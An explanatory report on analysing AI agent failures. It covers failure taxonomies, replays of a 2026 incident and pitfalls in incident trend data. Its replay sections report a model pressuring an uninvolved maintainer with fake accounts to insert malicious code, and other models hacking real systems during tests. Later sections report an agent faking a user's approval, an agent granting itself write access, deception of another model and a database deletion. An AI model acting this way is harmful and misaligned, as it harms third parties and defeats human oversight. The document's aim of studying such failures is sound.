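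Annotators marked every failure in a log before choosing the critical one. They found 295 failures in 44 runs of a system for web and file tasks, nearly seven per run, so anyone who stopped at the first failure would often miss the critical one. For one of these runs, an older dataset had listed a failure by the web-browsing agent as the cause. But the coordinating agent recovered by handing the job to a file-handling agent, and the run failed only later, after an error about a file that the system had made up.

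The critical step gets one of nine codes. Five are for an agent that ignored an instruction or its plan, invented information, made an invalid tool call, misread a tool's output or misunderstood the user's goal. Two are for a request that was incomplete or that no tool could carry out. The last two are for a safety control that blocked the agent and a system failure.

Three people independently annotated 30 of the logs, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, though these logs came from the same kinds of run the team had used to build its categories.

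Annotating a log took 20 to 24 minutes, so the team built AgentRx to automate it. A model writes rules that each step should satisfy, based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy and the log up to that point. For example, when an agent tells a customer that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, a rule checks the number by counting the options in the tool's response. AgentRx lists every broken rule with the evidence, and a model then uses the list to choose the critical step and its code. The table compares AgentRx, which uses GPT-5, with GPT-5 alone.

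| Kind of run | Median steps | Right step, model alone | Right step, AgentRx | Right code, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 30% | 43% | 47% |
| Cloud outages | 3 | 80% | 83% | 66% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 33% | 36% | 46% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 10 | 52% | 62% | 59% |

The high score on cloud outages is less impressive than it looks because a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. The scores in the AgentRx columns are probably a little too high, since they come from the best of several versions tested on the same logs, as with the revised prompts in the MIT pilot. However, a newer model than GPT-5 may do better.

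AgentRx sometimes picked a symptom instead of the cause. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that assumption. AgentRx picked step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent long after the run had gone wrong.

More worryingly, AgentRx can miss a whole category. The annotators blamed a third of the retail failures on incomplete requests, more than on anything else. AgentRx identified none of these failures in the two versions for which Barke and colleagues break down the results by code. A company that relied on its output could spend months improving the agent in other ways when it should have made the agent ask customers for more information.

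Another taxonomy, MAST by Cemri and colleagues, covers failures in systems where several agents work together. Barke and colleagues describe it as grouping failures by whether they concern the system's design, coordination between agents or the checking of results, to find patterns across many runs. It has no codes for invalid tool calls, unsupported requests, blocked actions or system failures. When Barke's team ran AgentRx on all 1,022 MAST logs, 7.6% received a code with no counterpart in MAST. Nobody had marked the critical steps in those logs, so it is unclear how many of AgentRx's codes were right. MAST seems better suited to deciding whether a design needs, say, an extra check on results, and AgentRx to finding out what went wrong in one run.

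A log starts when the run starts, so it doesn't record earlier decisions, such as Replit's choice of a single database.

To choose the critical step, annotators must also judge what would have happened if that step had gone differently. They judge this by reading, but someone who can restart the agent just before the step can check it.

### Replaying the July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who was not involved in the test. AISI had given the model open internet access and switched off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According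 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so the obvious candidate cause was that it mistakenly believed they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was not yet sure how far the agent had believed this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested this explanation.

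Long runs produce more text than a model can take in, so the software regularly replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In each replay, the model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the responses of websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. In separate branches, the researchers asked the model about its situation instead of letting it continue.

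After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 mostly answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it carried on with the attack in all 25 replays. The rate fell to 3 in 25 only when the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack. The 95% Wilson intervals are 87% to 100% before that section was added and 4% to 30% after, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

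A lack of information about the maintainer therefore doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on. The missing prohibition explains much more. The original exercise listed excluded targets, but the maintainer was not among them. The researchers tested the prohibition only together with the 16 clarifications, so it might have worked less well alone.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it continue with the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of this, although many human developers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of an artificial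 environment, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. These findings are good evidence that the answers were biased, but weaker evidence that the bias caused the attack, because nobody has rerun the attack with the bias removed.

The team also kept the situation the same and changed the model. In 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and between 0% and 8% for six other models. The cause must therefore lie partly in the model. The low rates may also depend on the exercise, though. When GPT-5.5, which never attempted delivery, stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

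### One explanation for three incidents

Anthropic had already replayed the three incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July the company said the models appeared to have attacked because they believed their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based solely on the model's own statements.

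The replays gave a different result for each incident. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that the environment was real, but in most replays it continued the attack.

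A coder who had only the July statement would have given all three incidents the same cause. Opus 4.7 may only need to be told which targets are allowed, but Mythos 5 needs more than better information. The internal model's decision to stop is closer to "chance", since the model usually didn't stop. The CIRAS scheme would code it as individual action because it looks like a successful recovery.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool responses from its incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies were much more likely to read the responses as coming from a real system than the model had been during the attack. This tests for bias more directly than the AISI interviews do, because the copies saw the same evidence and lacked only the task in progress.

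The source of the bias is still unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training. Anthropic had access and found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Adding more alignment exercises reduced the bias, so training can evidently affect it. Anthropic has an interest in this answer, and METR is investigating the incidents independently.

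### How a replay can mislead

An investigator may no longer have the model version that caused the incident. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. An investigator who replayed the July incident with Mythos 5.1 would probably conclude that it could not have happened.

Models also behave differently from one run to the next. If a behaviour occurs in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, it will be absent from all five of a set of five replays about 31% of the time. To detect reliably that a change has halved a rate of 20%, an investigator needs about 200 replays with the change and 200 without it. For AISI, 25 were enough because it began its replays just before the act, when Mythos 5 was almost certain to go ahead. As a result, these replays test why the model continued, not why it started.

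A replay never quite reproduces the original situation. AISI's began from an edited summary instead of the full history, and a simulator generated the responses. For an incident outside a laboratory, the investigator would also need the web pages, files and database as they were at the time. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on new models, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR notes that many of the public accounts contain very little information, so probably only the developers could replay those cases. The developers' logs should be usable, because METR found no case in which an agent had effectively erased evidence from them.

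A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real use, and one that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident replays. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so AISI does not attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Better training and greater awareness of being tested may both have contributed, and the published rates can't show how much each did.

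A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what led to the act, and the wording of a question alone can change the apparent finding. When AISI asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes in situations where they went on to attack. When it asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. Counting actions under changed conditions is safer than relying on a model's explanation. For example, Replit could test its agent's claim that it panicked at empty query results by replaying the run with non-empty results. If the agent deleted the database just as often, the claim would be wrong.

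### Returning the result to the record

For each factor coded "present", a second field should record whether it made a difference. Every cause taken from a narrative starts as "possible". It becomes "supported" if changing it alone changes the rate of the behaviour by more than chance would explain. It becomes "rejected" if the rate stays the same across enough replays to detect a difference that matters. The investigator should decide the number of replays, and what counts as a difference, before running them.

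A cause can be real even if correcting it in a replay doesn't change the outcome. Suppose an agent deletes a database whenever it reads an out-of-date file or receives a vague instruction, and both happened before the incident. The agent would still delete the database if only one were corrected, so an investigator who tested them separately would wrongly reject both. It is therefore worth changing a suspected cause together with the other candidates before rejecting it.

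Some causes don't need a replay. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer at all. Applied to the AISI incident, the rules give these values:

| Candidate cause | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The test gave the model open internet access | The attack was impossible without it | Supported |
| The model lacked information that the maintainer was real | Same rate of attack with up to 16 clarifications | Rejected for continuing the attack, possible for starting it |
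| No instruction put the maintainer off limits | With a prohibition added to the clarifications, 25 of 25 fell to 3 of 25 | Supported |
| A tendency of this model | 60% in simulated exercises, against 0% to 32% for other models | Supported, though test awareness makes the size uncertain |
| Reasoning biased towards finishing the task | Invalid arguments that all point one way, but no replay without the bias | Possible |
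| Training that favours convenient conclusions | No replay, and Anthropic found no rise during training | Possible |

The record should also include the exact model version, the point in the log where the replay started, the wording of the change, the number of replays in each condition and who ran them. Another investigator can then repeat the test, or see that a later model version has made it out of date.

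The record should keep the old status when a new one is added. If the record keeps Anthropic's July explanation, with its date, beside the September correction, anyone who coded the incidents in August can see which of their codes to change.

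## Reading trends from coded incidents

If the number of coded incidents per month rises, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more or reporting more of the failures, or the definition of an incident may have changed.

### Why a count can rise

The number of incidents in a collection depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents that reach the collection

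For someone deciding whether to use a system, the relevant measure of danger is the number of incidents per unit of use. Suppose people give AI agents 10 million tasks in one year and 30 million in the next, and a database records 100 incidents and then 200. Incidents have doubled but use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 per million tasks to 6.7. The total harm has still grown, and a charity that helps victims must plan for twice as many of them.

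This calculation assumes that the database records the same share of incidents in both years. The table keeps the recorded counts at 100 and 200 and varies only that share.

| Share of incidents recorded | Actual incidents | Incidents per million tasks | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | 1,000, then 2,000 | 100, then 67 | Down by a third |
| 10%, then 20% | 1,000, then 1,000 | 100, then 33 | Down by two-thirds |
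| 10%, then 5% | 1,000, then 4,000 | 100, then 133 | Up by a third |

Hardly anyone knows this share for AI incidents, so even a good figure for use doesn't settle whether the rate went up or down.

Changing the definition of an incident can affect the trend just as much. If the database began to accept near misses in the second year, and 60 of the 200 incidents were near misses, harmful incidents rose by 40% rather than doubling. The trend also depends on the unit used to measure use. If the average task took four times as long in the second year, the rate per hour of work fell by five-sixths.

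The share of incidents that reaches a collection also depends on what its editors are working on. Atherton warns that clusters in the AI Incident Database don't measure how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because the editor searched for them. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023, so a chart by date of entry would put both in 2026. A chart by date of event avoids this problem but undercounts recent months until the editors catch up. Several agent incidents from late July missed the batch because the editors processed them later.

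### How selection shapes the registry's percentages

Percentages depend on which kinds of report a collection receives, although, unlike counts, they don't change when every kind of report doubles. Kumar and colleagues show this dependence with the 487 records in their registry of agent incidents.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
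| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Realised harm occurs in 38% of the records. If researchers published another 200 demonstrations that harmed nobody, that share would drop to 27%, even though agents would be no safer.

Kumar and colleagues base most of their analysis on the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Realised harm occurred in 81 of these, or 24%, and the usual 95% interval runs from 20% to 29%. That interval treats the records as independent, but many come from the same websites, whose owners decide what to investigate and publish. When Kumar and colleagues instead drew random samples of websites, keeping each site's records together, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. One security research site supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm.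 Leaving it out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Even the wider interval describes only the uncertainty within this collection.

Selection also largely explains the registry's apparent link between autonomy and harm. The table's third column gives the share of records that came from attacks in the wild or safety failures, the two classes in which harm is common. The last column gives the share of records with realised harm in the full registry, after Kumar and colleagues reweighted each level of autonomy to have the same mix of disclosure classes.

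| Autonomy | Realised harm, main records | From attacks or safety failures | Realised harm, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 8% | 42% |
| Needs approval for consequential actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 31% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 56% | 45% |

The second and third columns nearly match, and the steady rise disappears after reweighting. The reweighted figures aren't reliable either, because some are based on only one or two records.

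### Asking a question that has a denominator

A method for separating danger from use comes from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They borrow from epidemiology, which has long had to work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts:

- the *subject*, meaning who or what is at risk
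- the *opportunity*, which exposes the subject to harm
- the *risk event*, a harm that someone can count
- the *timeframe*

For the database deletions, an analyst could ask, "Among companies that give a coding agent write access to live data, how many lose data each year through the agent's actions?" To answer, the analyst must decide whether to count companies that recover their data. The analyst also needs the number of companies that give agents such access, which is missing.

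The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings. In tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, and incident databases supply a minimum for the harm. In tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains, which is tier 4. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

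Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the directions of the rate and of exposure determine the trajectory.

| | Rate falling | Rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish either direction, the question is "unclassifiable". The earlier example, in which incidents doubled and use tripled, would be "mitigating" if reporting stayed the same.

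That label is a little too encouraging. Mengesha and colleagues point out that total harm can keep growing when it applies, but they also take it as a sign that safeguards are working. A rate can fall for other reasons. If careful companies adopt agents later than reckless ones, their arrival will lower the average rate even if no company improves its safeguards.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try the method on conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations each year, in 2024 and 2025, had the system encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them.

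The counts from the incident databases were hard to interpret. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching incidents for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2025 incidents covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Nearly all of the increase in instances came from two entries about groups, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a study of harmful chatbot characters. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and entries that didn't describe individual cases, Mengesha and colleagues had one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

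Mengesha and colleagues therefore built tier 2 estimates from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated from OpenAI's published tests that about 60% of ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these shares to all chatbots, which they estimated had 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

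| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| With an undesirable response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Rate | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as "mitigating", with medium confidence. After adding rough margins of error, they give this classification a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". An analyst who looked only at harm would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

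The two estimates are less separate than they are meant to be, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses. The fall in the rate therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own product. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved, but if a third of the 2025 conversations took place on chatbots that stayed at 60%, the overall rate would still have fallen to about 42%. The direction of the change seems fairly secure if OpenAI's figures are sound, but the estimates in millions are much less secure.

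The method works poorly for deliberate harm, since attackers don't declare their attempts and few people report the failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using the population that scammers might target, rather than the number of people actually targeted. Comparing two periods also hides anything that happens within them, such as a spike that has passed by the end of the year.

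### 698 incidents from X

The Loss of Control Observatory works without a denominator. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its first results. They define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's developers or users. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, such as disobeying the user openly. They collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and filtered them in four steps:

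1. A search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot, and scheming-related behaviour has to be a better explanation than an ordinary error. There were 895 posts with at least 5 points.
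4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, first by similar wording and then by product and type of action within 60 days. They checked 14 viral cases by hand. This left 698 incidents.

To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts, and their weighted kappa was 0.70. The model's kappa with their consensus was 0.77, but this comparison makes the model look better than it should, as the one in MIT's pilot did. More importantly, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. Raising the threshold by one point would leave 182, so the total depends heavily on borderline judgements.

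The Kiro outage is one example, although Amazon disputes that AI caused it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain the outage and several database deletions better than scheming does. The total is best read as a count of agents that visibly went against their users' wishes, whatever the reason.

### What could explain the rise

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare this with two baselines: the number of posts that passed the first model's screening, which grew 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction, which grew 1.3-fold. General talk about misbehaving AI therefore can't explain the whole rise, and neither can chance, because the difference is highly statistically significant.

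Coding errors are also unlikely to explain the rise if the model's error rate stayed the same. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were false alarms, the same rate among 1.7 times as many posts would have produced only about 112 in the last month. The error rate could have changed, though, if more of the later posts showed long agent logs, which are harder to judge than chats. Hand-coding a random sample of posts from each month would show whether it did.

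Growth in agent use is harder to rule out. Neither baseline measures it, since people can run many more agents without posting more complaints about AI in general. The 1.7-fold growth in screened posts leaves a 2.9-fold rise unexplained. In the same five months, developers released OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and a series of models built for agentic work. If X users gave agents about three times as many tasks by March, incidents per task may not have risen.

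Users' habits may have changed too. A post counts only if it includes a screenshot or shared chat, so the total will rise if people become more careful about attaching evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this possibility along with wider adoption, more capable models and a greater tendency to misbehave, but they don't claim to have separated these explanations. That would require knowing in how many interactions a model could have schemed but did not. AI companies could supply something close to this number from their own monitoring.

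### The counts for summer 2026

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported in August that the Observatory's July count was almost double June's. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). By 9 August it had identified 1,664 incidents. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March.

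June's count works out at 5.3 incidents a day, about half the March peak. By early August the count had more than doubled from that low, to a record only 8% above the March peak, so the apparent growth depends heavily on which month is the baseline. Agents are unlikely to have become half as dangerous by June and then twice as dangerous again within weeks. Changes in what people notice and post seem a likelier explanation for at least part of the swing.

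Publicity about incidents in July may also have led users to examine their own agents' logs and post what they found. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August by the security think tank IST, describes several incidents that had surfaced in the preceding weeks, including the breach of Hugging Face. Comparing the daily counts just before and after OpenAI disclosed that breach on 21 July would be a simple test of this effect.

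The totals probably understate the problem. Eastern Eye reports that most of the 2026 cases came from software developers, and that an event enters the database only if someone notices it, recognises its importance and posts about it on X. A hospital clerk whose agent ignores an instruction is unlikely to do any of these. The undercount would not distort the trend if it stayed constant, but it will shrink as more people become familiar with agents, which will raise the count even if incidents become no more common.

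The OECD's monitor, a separate collection, filed a news story about the July count as an AI incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. That single record covers more than 300 events, some of which may have records of their own. Anyone who adds the two collections together will count the summer's incidents both individually and as part of this record.

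### Comparisons that don't need a rate

For fifty years, NASA analysts have used voluntary reports from pilots to find hazards, even though those reports can't establish trends either. Coded AI incidents are useful in the same way, because many questions can be answered without knowing how common a failure is.

The simplest use of coded incidents is finding similar cases. An engineer who plans to let an agent publish a website after a person approves it could search the Observatory's incidents for faked approvals. She would find one in which Claude wrote a message authorising the deployment, deployed the site, and then claimed the message came from the user. That one case is enough reason to store approvals somewhere the agent can't write.

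A collection can also show that a mechanism occurs outside the laboratory. In other cases from X, a Gemini agent changed a configuration file to give itself write access, and a coding agent got another company's model to transcribe a video by falsely claiming the task would help people with hearing impairments. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* serves the same purpose, and 25 of its 44 cases combine overreach with deception. A mechanism's absence from such a list is much weaker evidence that it doesn't occur. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no model deliberately underperforming on a test, but ordinary users don't run the tests that could reveal it.

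Comparing real failures with a set of safety tests shows what the tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues sorted InjecAgent's 1,054 tests by the kind of product each resembles, using the registry's 12 categories. There were 434 tests for workplace assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents, but none for the other nine categories, which include consumer chatbots and multi-agent systems. InjecAgent also leaves out failures with no attacker, because an attacker plants an instruction in every test. The registry contains 92 such safety failures, and 87 of them caused real harm.

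A test designer would cover such failures by leaving out the attacker and varying the workload, the permissions or the state of the system. For the Replit deletion, they could declare a code freeze and then return empty query results. Kumar and colleagues add that the number of records in a gap doesn't determine its priority. Ninety-two records may reflect journalists' interests, but one well-documented failure is enough to justify the test.

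Incident reports can still reveal trends where reporting is compulsory and someone measures how much the systems are used. For example, crash reports for self-driving cars, combined with the distance driven, come much closer to giving an incident rate than any data available for AI agents.

### Marking a change of codebook

A constant bias largely cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. The comparison is valid only if the method of measurement stays the same. A new definition makes counts from before and after the change hard to compare, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns about its own overhauls. A new coding model, a revised prompt, a different search term or an additional source causes the same problem. If the Observatory added Reddit, as its researchers hope to, its count would jump even if incidents had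 not become more common.

When a codebook changes, the best remedy is to code one period under both versions. Suppose coders find 40 incidents of excessive access in March's reports using the old codebook and 60 using the new one. In April, they find 66 using the new codebook. A chart that switched codebooks in April would show a rise of 65%, from 40 to 66, but the rise under the new codebook is 10%, from 60 to 66. The chart should show both figures for March, with a visible gap between the old line and the new one and a note on what changed in the codebook.

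Multiplying every earlier month's count by 1.5 joins the lines correctly only if the new definition would have raised the counts in those months by half too. This becomes doubtful as the kinds of incident change. Recoding a random sample of the older reports under the new definition would test it. If a language model does the coding, recoding the whole archive may take little work, but the hand-coded check sample then needs recoding as well.

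Each code should include the codebook version and who or what assigned it. Kumar and colleagues do this for the security labels that a rule added after the original coding, so an analyst can exclude those labels to keep an older series consistent. Repairing a series by recoding it also requires the original text, which is unavailable if the collection stores only links to posts and users have deleted the posts.
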